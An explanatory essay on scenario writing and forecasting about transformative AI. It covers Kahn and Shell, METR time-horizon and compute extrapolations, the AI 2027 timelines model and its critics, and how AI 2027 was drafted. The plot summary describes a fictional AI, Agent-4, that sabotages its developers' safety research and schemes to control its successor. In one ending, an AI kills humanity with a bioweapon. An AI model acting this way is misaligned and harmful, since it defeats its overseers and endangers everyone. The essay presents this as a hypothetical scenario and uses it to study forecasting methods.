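# Scenario Writing and Fiction as Ways to Make Transformative AI Futures Concrete

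## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast or a novel?

A scenario describes a series of causally linked events leading from the present to a possible future. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and companies and governments later did the same. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to work out how advanced AI might affect economies, governments and international security. Claims on that subject are often too general to examine, but an author writing a scenario has to decide who does what, when and why.

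A dated version of the claim that AI will transform diplomacy within ten years might go like this. In 2028 an American company hands most of its research over to AI systems. In the spring of 2029 those systems design a lie detector that works reliably on people. By then the United States and China have spent a year failing to agree on a treaty to limit AI, because neither government can tell whether the other would cheat. That summer they agree to a daily lie-detector test in which the leaders of both countries must answer whether they know of any violation, and they sign the treaty in the autumn. Meanwhile the American president has begun to test officials for loyalty. Many fail, and a political crisis follows.

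The dates are illustrative, but the chain of causes comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI and co-author of the scenario AI 2027. He recounts it in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news. His team was running war games to prepare for AI 2027 when players proposed that very capable AI systems should build a better polygraph. Both the treaty and the crisis grew out of that proposal, and Kokotajlo says the team had not been thinking about lie detectors before it.

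Almost nothing that happens before 2036 could refute the general claim, because nobody has said what counts as transforming diplomacy. The dated version can fail at half a dozen points, and a reader can challenge each one. For instance, leaders who expect a daily test could avoid learning what their own laboratories are doing, and then pass the test honestly. But every added step makes the whole story less likely. Six steps that each have an 80 percent chance, given the steps before them, have only about a 26 percent chance of all happening. Kokotajlo accepts this and calls the probability of AI 2027 happening exactly as written "extremely small".

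### Predicting, exploring and recommending

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. "There is a 20 percent chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting AI by the end of 2029" is a forecast. It doesn't include how the treaty would come about, so the treaty could be signed for reasons the forecaster never considered. A scenario describes the sequence of events that leads to an outcome, but its author doesn't have to think that sequence is likely.

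*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) draws on an older scheme that sorts scenarios by the question they address: what will happen, what can happen, or how people can reach a specific target. A scenario forecast is an author's best guess about what will happen, written down so that others can check it later. Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen. They usually come in sets, and people write them to prepare for several futures without assuming that any one of them will occur. A normative scenario describes a future that its author recommends and the steps that would lead there.

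The lie-detector story could be any of these. It is a scenario forecast if its author considers it the most likely course of events. It is exploratory if a planning team compares it with a future without a treaty and asks which policies would work in both. It is normative if its author wants the treaty and offers the story as a way to get it. A vignette is a short scenario, one to a few pages long, and can have any of these purposes.

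Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers that use scenarios to explore emerging technologies and found no unified terminology. Researchers doing similar work call it speculative design, scenario building or what-if scenarios. Of the papers, 21 deal mainly with AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

AI scenarios also use several terms for the technology itself. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI differ between authors, so two scenarios that both place it in 2030 may describe quite different events. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion is a period of rapid AI progress caused by AI systems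 doing AI research, and in many scenarios it leads from AGI to superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend, and how a scenario ends often depends on whether this succeeds.

### Kahn and the war nobody had fought

The word "scenario" came to strategy from the film industry. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), Leo Rosten, a screenwriter and humorist who also worked for the RAND Corporation, took a slightly old-fashioned Hollywood term for a film outline and applied it to his colleagues' stories about the future. RAND was a research organisation that served the US Air Force, and Herman Kahn, the physicist who made the method famous, joined it in 1947. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that nuclear strategy needed theory because nobody had ever fought the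 kind of war that planners expected. Kahn wrote out how such a war might go.

Kahn's best-known example is the Doomsday Machine, from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He imagined a computer that controlled enough hydrogen bombs to end all life on Earth and would set them off if the Soviet Union attacked the United States. He pointed out that the machine would kill everyone even if American defences shot down almost all the Soviet missiles and bombers and only five cities were lost. Kahn did not expect anyone to build it. He was criticising the Eisenhower administration's doctrine of "massive retaliation", which also threatened an overwhelming response to a limited attack.

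Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in 1961 and turned to business and social questions. In France, Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel were developing a similar practice around the same time. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write in *Living in the Futures*, a history of scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, that the Americans came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what should happen. Shell's planners knew both traditions but did not follow either.

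### Shell before the oil shock

In 1965 Shell introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system for planning six years ahead on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Some of Shell's planners doubted that oil demand and supply could keep growing together for decades. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) reports from Shell's planning papers that two of them, Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, took part in a 1967 Hudson Institute exercise, directed by Kahn, that looked ahead to 2000. Wack led Shell's work on the business environment from 1971 to 1981.

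The planners' early scenarios were not much use. For France, they combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, into four scenarios that only restated what managers already knew was uncertain. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, calls such exercises "first-generation" scenarios. The work became more useful when the planners separated what was still open from what earlier events had already settled. Wack illustrates the settled part with heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can say that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later.

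The planners found something similar in the oil market by studying the exporting countries one at a time. The oil companies' reasoning implied that Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But its government could not usefully spend that much income, and oil in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. Indonesia could have spent the money but lacked the reserves. Wack's team concluded that no exporter had both the reserves and the motive to meet the demand Western companies expected, so prices would rise sharply, though the team could not say exactly when.

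In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers, in two families. In the A family, a supply disruption came in 1975, when a price agreement between producers and oil companies was due for renegotiation. For the B family, the planners assumed, as most managers did, that there would be enough oil, and worked out what else would have to be true. One B scenario, called "three miracles", required huge oil finds in every major region at once, producer governments willing to pump whatever consumers wanted, and no wars, accidents or surges in demand, because no spare capacity would remain. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province about a 30 percent chance of yielding enough. If the provinces are independent, the chance that even three would all do so is less than 3 percent. The planners wrote this scenario to show managers how much their existing plans took for granted,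 not to have anyone prepare for it.

The managers were interested but mostly carried on as before. Over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He decided that a well-documented picture of the future was of little use unless it changed the picture of the world that managers based their decisions on. For the 1973 scenarios, his team dropped the B family and treated the disruption as certain. It also added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret having prepared too early. In October 1973, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and the price of crude rose from around $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks.

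### What the record supports

This has become the founding success story of scenario planning, and retellings have enlarged it. The magazine strategy+business credits the method with warning Shell's directors of the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse of the oil market and the fall of the Soviet Union. Mind Tools, a management-training website, adds that Shell rose from seventh to second among oil companies by profitability in a single year. In a booklet celebrating 40 years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) claims financial gains "running into the billions of dollars" from refineries and installations that it sold or decided not to replace.

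Only part of this story is documented. Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario operation. They report that the first oil-price scenarios reached senior executives by mid-1971, well before the embargo. The 1972 set got the direction right but the date wrong by more than a year. Wack says that the 1973 set worked much better and helped Shell to decentralise and so adjust faster, but he was describing his own team's work. He also says that the embargo itself convinced any managers who still had doubts.

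There is also little sign that Shell predicted events better than its rivals. Andersson mentions a BP study from around 1967 that, too, predicted that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, would constrain supply. Wilkinson and Kupers, who are sympathetic to the method, say they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies. As for the profits, a company can climb a ranking for many reasons, so Shell's climb is weak evidence for the method without some estimate of what it would have earned if it had not used scenarios.

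Andersson argues that Shell was recommending a future while appearing only to explore several. Shell also showed its scenarios to governments, and the scenarios repeatedly contrasted a harmonious world of open markets and multinational companies with a declining one under heavy state control. The archive doesn't establish what every planner intended, but this contrast makes it hard to see the scenarios as neutral.

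### A best guess or a plausible story

Kokotajlo's view of the purpose of a scenario is nearly the opposite of Shell's. When Sun raised the complaint that AI 2027 is "just sci-fi", Kokotajlo answered that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess correctly. A novelist can include a rebellion because the plot needs one, but someone writing a scenario forecast has to think that a rebellion is what would happen next. Kokotajlo saw both approaches at an early workshop of AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, where some participants wrote timelines with dates, as he did, and others invented a character and described an ordinary day in 2035.

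Readers cannot tell from the quality of the prose whether a text is a scenario, a forecast or a novel. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote AI 2027 several times to make it more engaging, but according to Kokotajlo, the events remained the team's best guess. Readers have to take his word for what the team intended, but they can compare the dates and quantities in the text with what happens.

Foresight practitioners, who build scenarios for organisations, mostly avoid predicting what will happen. Wilkinson and Kupers state this rule in a heading, "Make It Plausible, Not Probable", and *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) likewise insists that scenarios are "not projections, predictions, or preferences". Wack's reason was that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and managers learn to trust their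 forecasts, which then miss the major shifts that make a whole strategy obsolete. Managers also readily treat scenarios as forecasts. When Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers tended to pick the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the planners normally offered two.

Planners never followed the rule quite so strictly in practice. Wack's team considered the A family of scenarios the most likely outcome in 1972, and by 1973 it had no doubt that a disruption was coming. It would hardly have put so much effort into undermining the managers' confidence otherwise. The planners asked their audience to accept that the scenarios were plausible, but they also had a forecast of their own.

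Still, the two aims call for different tests. A scenario forecast should be checked against what happens. Since a long story will almost certainly go wrong somewhere, it is fairest to score its claims one at a time and to ask whether the causes its author relied on were really at work. An exploratory scenario can succeed without coming true, as "three miracles" did for any manager who stopped believing it would happen. The test is whether its users noticed an assumption, changed a plan or reacted faster than they otherwise would have. That is harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with similar people who never saw the scenario. A normative scenario should be judged on whether its steps would work and whether the future they lead to is worth reaching.

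An author who calls a scenario a prediction when events match it, and an exploration when they don't, can never be shown wrong. Shell's booklet says its scenarios were never absolute predictions, but also credits them with foreseeing the possibility of the 1973 shock. It says they could not have given the date of the 2011 Arab Spring, but had highlighted the conditions for it. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects plenty of criticism in 2027 for whatever his team got wrong, and counts being open to that criticism among the reasons for writing a scenario down.

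## What makes a scenario specific and grounded in current trends?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes more specific predictions than "AI agents will become popular," which is as hard to check as the claim that AI will transform diplomacy. Its entry for mid-2025 describes companies advertising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, as personal assistants. The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month, and the assistants struggle to win many users. By the end of 2025, a reader could look up the prices, but the claim about users is harder to settle because the scenario doesn't say how many there would be.

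The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that completed a set of AI scenarios in 2025, attaches thresholds to claims like these. It counts AI uptake as quick once more than a billion people use AI systems every week. An international safety agreement has to be binding and include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the EU and China, so a joint statement by Washington and Beijing wouldn't count.

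A threshold only helps if somebody can measure it. One of CFG's tests for large-scale misuse of AI is whether it changes an election outcome by more than 3 percent, but nobody can observe what the result would have been without the AI. Another parameter is whether AI agents can make AI research three times as fast, even if no company uses them that way. A company could have such agents for months before outsiders learned of it.

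A specific scenario also has identifiable actors who want something. The leading company in AI 2027 is called OpenBrain, a name invented to avoid singling out a real firm, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain would therefore lose its lead if it stopped work for a year to make its systems safer, so an author who wants it to stop has to explain why it would accept the loss. CFG calls a developer a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead, partly because a lead of that size would give it time to work on alignment.

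Each step in a scenario also needs a cause. CFG dropped scenarios in which the United States and China enter an AI arms race before AI can automate AI research, arguing that governments would not make AI a high enough security priority before then. A reader who thinks drones and cyberattacks are reason enough for an arms race can reject that step and keep the rest.

But an author can invent exact dates and quantities as easily as vague ones, so readers also need to know where the numbers came from.

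### From a measured trend to an event

One way to ground a scenario is to extend a trend that researchers have measured repeatedly, consider what could speed it up or slow it down, and work out which events would follow. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calls a straight line on a graph "a great place for a forecast to start".

The straight line comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon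 measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Suppose an author wants to know when an AI model will reach a time horizon of one work-month, or about 167 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as read in October 2026, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take a roughly 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. The date depends on how long each doubling takes, and METR's estimates differ by period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more tasks, puts the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. A third value, 207 days, is close to the seven months that METR first reported for 2019 to 2025.

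| Doubling time | Time needed for 3.8 doublings | Month in which the horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 207 days | 26 months | April 2028 |

The starting point is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so reaching a one-month horizon could take 4 to 15 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or 10 to 34 months if it doubles every 207 days. Reaching a one-month horizon at an 80 percent success rate would take longer. The model's 80 percent horizon is only about 70 minutes, about 7.2 doublings short of a month. If the doubling times are the same, that would take 21 months at 89 days per doubling and 49 months at 207.

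A prediction of "167 hours by January 2027" would also be hard to check, even though it gives a number and a date. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This was still the latest logged update in early October. METR would therefore need longer tasks to tell whether the prediction had come true. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure, so a careful author would recalculate the trend before relying on it.

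Growth could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the 2026 update, predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizable share of computing spending, because a company can multiply a small part of its budget by ten in a year but can't easily do that with the whole budget. AI systems that help with AI research could speed up growth. METR fits a plain exponential because it described the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR sees no sign of the slowdown that would justify an S-shaped curve.

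The last step, from a number to an event, needs the most care. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. METR compares the people who set its task times to new hires or freelancers without much background knowledge, and it finds that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole. A one-month horizon therefore supports a scene in which a software company gives an agent a well-specified month-long project and gets a working program about half the time. To have the company dismiss its engineers that spring, the author would also have to assume that checking a month of possibly faulty work costs less than doing it, and that the agent can cope with vague requests.

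### Training compute in CFG's scenarios

Many AI scenarios also rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. CFG starts from 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate for xAI's Grok 3, which it treats as the largest training run completed in 2024. It then gives each group of scenarios a growth rate and a second number that sets how much that rate falls each year. The decline represents shortages of electricity, advanced chips and good training data, and delays in passing signals between processors as training runs get larger.

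If g is the growth in the first year and d is the yearly reduction, growth is g in the first year, g × d in the second and g × d² in the third. Multiplying these together gives the size of the largest run after n years:

C(n) = C(0) × g^n × d^(n(n−1)/2)

In CFG's Plateau scenarios, where AI progress stalls, g is 2.5 and d is 0.7. In the Take-off scenarios, which lead to superintelligence, g is 3.5 and d is 0.9.

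| Year | Plateau: growth | Plateau: largest run (FLOP) | Take-off: growth | Take-off: largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.5 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2026 | 1.75 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 3.15 | 5.1 × 10^27 |
| 2027 | 1.23 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.84 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

After three years, the largest run in Take-off is almost six times as large as the one in Plateau, although the first-year growth rates were similar. In the fourth year, the growth factor in Plateau falls to 0.86, so the largest run of 2028 is smaller than that of 2027. This matches one of CFG's Plateau stories, in which a big run in 2027 disappoints and nobody trains a new large model the year after.

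CFG cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which found that training runs of up to 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. Extended to 2030, the formula puts Take-off at 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, which is over that limit. If the yearly reduction already applied in 2025, the result would be 9 × 10^28, just under it. Exceeding the limit isn't a contradiction, because CFG allows runs that build on earlier training to go beyond Epoch's figure, but it does show that Take-off needs nearly all the compute that is physically possible.

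The sixfold gap reflects CFG's assumptions and shouldn't be read as a finding. CFG says that it chose the growth rates to match the stories, and that the comparison between scenarios is more useful than any single number. The starting point is measured, and Epoch's analysis provides a ceiling. Between the two, CFG fits the numbers to the stories and sometimes overrides the formula. Growth slows after a major AI incident in 2028 in the Diplomacy scenarios, and after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in Hot War. The calculation is still useful because CFG has to put a number on "fast" growth, and readers can check whether a story needs more computing power than anyone could build.

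### How AI 2027's authors arrived at a date

AI 2027 depends much more heavily on a trend, because its plot needs a particular kind of AI to arrive early in 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) call this AI a superhuman coder. A company with such a system could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

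Their simpler method extends METR's trend. In March 2025 the best public model had an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 work-months. Eli Lifland chose 10 work-years because he expected METR's tidy tasks to leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

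They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Each gave a probability of 45 or 50 percent to a constant doubling time and 40 or 45 percent to one that keeps shrinking, so that every doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The remaining 10 percent went to slowing growth. Using only the central estimates, the choices give these dates:

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
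|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 work-years (Lifland) | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of about 80. That difference moves the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if it shrinks. Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models in-house than they sell. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which made the dates earlier. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs from ranges. Both got a median of 2027, with 80 percent intervals of 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic and 2025 to 2039 for Lifland.

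Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from the point when AI systems match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about eight hours. The forecasters listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without feedback, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had not thought of, along with two smaller gaps. The method gave Lifland a median of 2028 and Jurkovic a median of 2027. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who allowed more time for most of the gaps, arrived at 2032.

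A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing such gaps in advance, and that new ones have tended to appear once AI systems closed the old ones. People once considered chess a test of general intelligence, for example. One of the scenario's authors replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, but agreed that the history deserves attention.

After allowing for politics and the economy, Lifland's median forecast was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2033. AI 2027 is set earlier because its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, which is the year by which the event has an even chance of happening. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining this because readers had taken the title for a firm prediction.

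### Titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models. Much of it concerns the curve with the shrinking doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, any number of doublings takes at most 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028. The date would be the same if the starting model could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond. Titotal thought that such a strange curve needed strong evidence, and found little for it. Even the "constant" version accelerates once the forecasters add AI's help with research.

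Titotal also showed that the data were consistent with very different forecasts. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's original series, which had only 11 points, and both matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. With other defensible choices about which points to trust, he could forecast the superhuman coder in less than a year, in ten years or never.

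The remaining complaint from titotal was about false precision. The supplement shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates based on the forecasters' own judgement, which differed from the curve. A graph the team had shared widely did not come from the model either. He argued that a casual reader would see the code and charts and assume the date came from the data.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded the point about the graph and said they should have explained the role of judgement better, but they did not accept that the model was useless. They argued that nobody has data on several things that will affect the date, and that leaving those things out is also a guess. Their longer answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, again admitted a few mistakes but disagreed with most of the criticisms. *The practical value of flawed models*,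 by a third party, accepts titotal's technical points but finds him too confident about what follows from them.

The supplement now carries several corrections. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model after suggestions from another reader, and his medians moved 18 months later under the first method and 15 months later under the second. In December, the forecasters withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth, added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and reported a bug. The code was meant to make AI's contribution to research grow slowly at first, so that in one example research would run 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point. It instead gave 3.06, and this error had made the median about nine months earlier.

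Later measurements have not settled the argument about the curve. The 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025. By February 2026, it would have reached about 45 minutes with a seven-month doubling time, about 80 with a constant 4.5-month doubling time, and about 95 with the shrinking doubling time, not counting any speed-up from AI-assisted research. The measured value for Claude Opus 4.6 that month is about 70 minutes, with a confidence interval from 27 to 170. All three projections fall inside that interval, and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

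Titotal is right, then, that the trend alone could not have produced the 2027 date, because the choice of curve moves the date by years. The authors can fairly answer that anyone who wants a date has to choose some curve, and they published their inputs and code, which let titotal examine the model in detail. The exercise supports the claim that superhuman coders could arrive within a few years if progress keeps accelerating, but it isn't precise enough to predict the month. As of August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put actual progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

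### Elections and leaders' choices

Some of the most important steps in an AI scenario can't be extrapolated from a trend. CFG lists the 2024 US presidential election among the factors that could shape AI development, through export controls on chips, rules for openly released models and the rivalry with China. Polls can give a candidate's odds of winning, but there is no data series from which to extrapolate a new president's decision on chip exports. CFG was still drafting its scenarios during Donald Trump's campaign and had to update them as events unfolded.

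Leaders' choices are even harder to ground in trends, because two governments in the same position can act differently. CFG at first assumed that a state-backed AI race would end in open conflict. Some of the experts it consulted thought governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long rivalry, so CFG wrote both endings. The technology develops in much the same way until the endings diverge, so data on training compute would not help a reader choose between them. An author can cite incentives and past government behaviour, but should say that this part of the scenario rests on judgement.

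Forecasters usually handle events that could interrupt a trend by assuming they won't happen or by adding extra time. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters moved their predicted date about a year later, mainly because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or AI companies might stumble or have other priorities. Lifland and Jurkovic's models assume that no government slows AI development and that the companies don't choose to slow down. If a president halted large training runs in 2026, the models' dates would no longer apply, but the halt wouldn't show whether the trend had been right. Assuming no slowdown is awkward for a scenario author, because the more alarming the technology becomes in the story, the less believable it is that nobody tries to stop it.

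## How is a single detailed timeline written?

An author who knows all the trends may still not know what should happen from one month of a story to the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by starting in the present and repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until they reached the end of the story.

### The plot of AI 2027

OpenBrain, the fictional American company in the lead, spends 2025 and 2026 building enormous data centres and training AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster. China has too few chips to keep up, so its government starts merging the country's AI research into one project. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, the superhuman coder, and by September it has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. With 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running, the company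 makes a year's progress on algorithms every week.

Agent-4 doesn't have the goals OpenBrain tried to give it. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of the company, and OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work. In October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is inconclusive, and the Chinese project is only two months behind. The two endings branch from the committee's decision.

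In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-5 wins the trust of politicians and military leaders, and the United States uses its AI to build large numbers of robots. Once there are enough of them, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, outlined in AI Futures Project's *Summary*, the United States combines its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can monitor. These systems help build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is misaligned but weaker, and it cooperates in return for resources in deep space. The few committee members have power over humanity's future, and in this story they mostly use it well.

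### Drafting forwards and starting again

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on the scenario for a couple of months in 2024 before Thomas Larsen, Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean joined them. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They threw out the draft and started over many times. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the draft that became AI 2027 dates from December 2024.

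He had worked in much the same way on *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a scenario covering 2022 to 2026. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if all of it had happened. He argued that most authors write stories backwards, choosing an ending and then arranging events to reach it. Working forwards gives an author less opportunity to steer the story towards a conclusion they already favour.

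Working forwards has its own weakness, because choosing the most likely event at each step doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose a story can begin with event A, which has a 60 percent chance of happening, or event B, which has a 40 percent chance. Three equally likely events could follow A, while one particular event has a 90 percent chance of following B. An author who picks A and then one of its three continuations has a story with a 20 percent chance of happening, while B and its likely continuation have a 36 percent chance. Starting again lets authors catch this mistake, because they know where each early choice led.

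The longer a draft gets, the more work it takes to change. Between the start of the AI 2027 project and its publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the story in 2027, which was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, partly because "it would be annoying to change".

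### War games, comments and rewriting

For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended straight lines on graphs. For 2027, it raised its estimates of those trends because AI in the story greatly speeds up AI research, which also makes progress much harder to predict. Manuel's copy of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the team's note about this. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating people at every task, but the team thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, in anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The month-by-month headings for 2027 therefore look much more exact than the forecast behind them.

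When the writers reached this part, they paused to run tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games where participants decide what governments, companies or AI systems do. About 25 of these games informed the scenario. They start at April 2027 in the story because, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, that is the last period that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The team considered turning the events of one game directly into the scenario, but decided to write its own version, using the games for inspiration.

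The team also sent drafts for comment several times. In the largest round, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people commented, including technical researchers, think-tank staff in Washington and congressional staffers. The people the team thanks by name include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims that AGI is near.

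Reviewers could not settle every question. The team asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 presidential election, and Kokotajlo summarised their answers as "nobody knows". The scenario has Vice President Vance winning, but Kokotajlo says readers shouldn't read much into that. The team waited for the result of the 2024 election, since it would be known before publication. In an early draft, SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, became law. The bill failed, and the published scenario contains no meaningful regulation of AI.

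The team then spent a couple of months incorporating comments and building the website with Lightcone Infrastructure. During that time, Alexander, who had been volunteering part-time since October 2024, rewrote the text to make it flow.

Much of the boring material is in the footnotes, and some of it changes how a reader should take the story. The mid-2025 agents struggle to win users, and a footnote adds a more easily checked prediction that they will score 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which skilled people score about 70 percent. The Department of Defense signs a contract with OpenBrain in late 2026, and the team explains in a footnote that it isn't at all confident about the type of contract and chose one to be concrete.

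The most important footnote concerns Agent-4. In the main text, Agent-4 simply "gets caught" working against the company, but in the footnote Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it very plausible that nobody would catch it. The leak, the public outcry and the committee's vote all depend on Agent-4 being caught. If the researchers had noticed nothing, the story would have no branch point, and OpenBrain would probably have carried on much as it does in the race ending.

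Longer arguments went into supplements on computing power, security, the goals AI systems might develop, when the superhuman coder will arrive (a date taken from the timelines model), and how fast progress will be after that. This keeps the story readable, but someone who reads only the story will miss most of the doubts, so the authors will seem surer than they are.

### A second ending

The team finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown ending was harder to write and went through several drafts. In a footnote, AI Futures Project explains that the team was this time "trying to get it to reach a good outcome" from a difficult situation.

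So for the slowdown ending, the team did some of the backwards writing that Kokotajlo had warned about in 2021. Readers shouldn't treat the two endings as equally likely, or assume that the team wrote both by simply asking what came next. The slowdown ending is closer to an account of what would have to happen after October 2027 for people to survive. It isn't a normative scenario either, because the team says it does not recommend the slowdown as a plan. In 2026 the same group published a future it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

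Branches can also start from a changed premise. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind at the start of 2027. The team made this change because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. With this kind of branch, an author can reuse much of the earlier work and explore the effect of one assumption.

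### Half a year for five people, or two months for one

Kokotajlo roughly estimates that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year of full-time work, though later in the same interview he says a full year. *What 2026 looks like* took him about two months at half-time. By these estimates, the earlier scenario took about one person-month and AI 2027 took at least 30.

The earlier scenario began at an online workshop that AI Impacts held in June 2021. Participants wrote vignettes about how AI might develop, criticised the implausible parts of each other's stories and revised their own. Kokotajlo spent a couple of hours there starting his, then expanded it into a blog post and published it that August.

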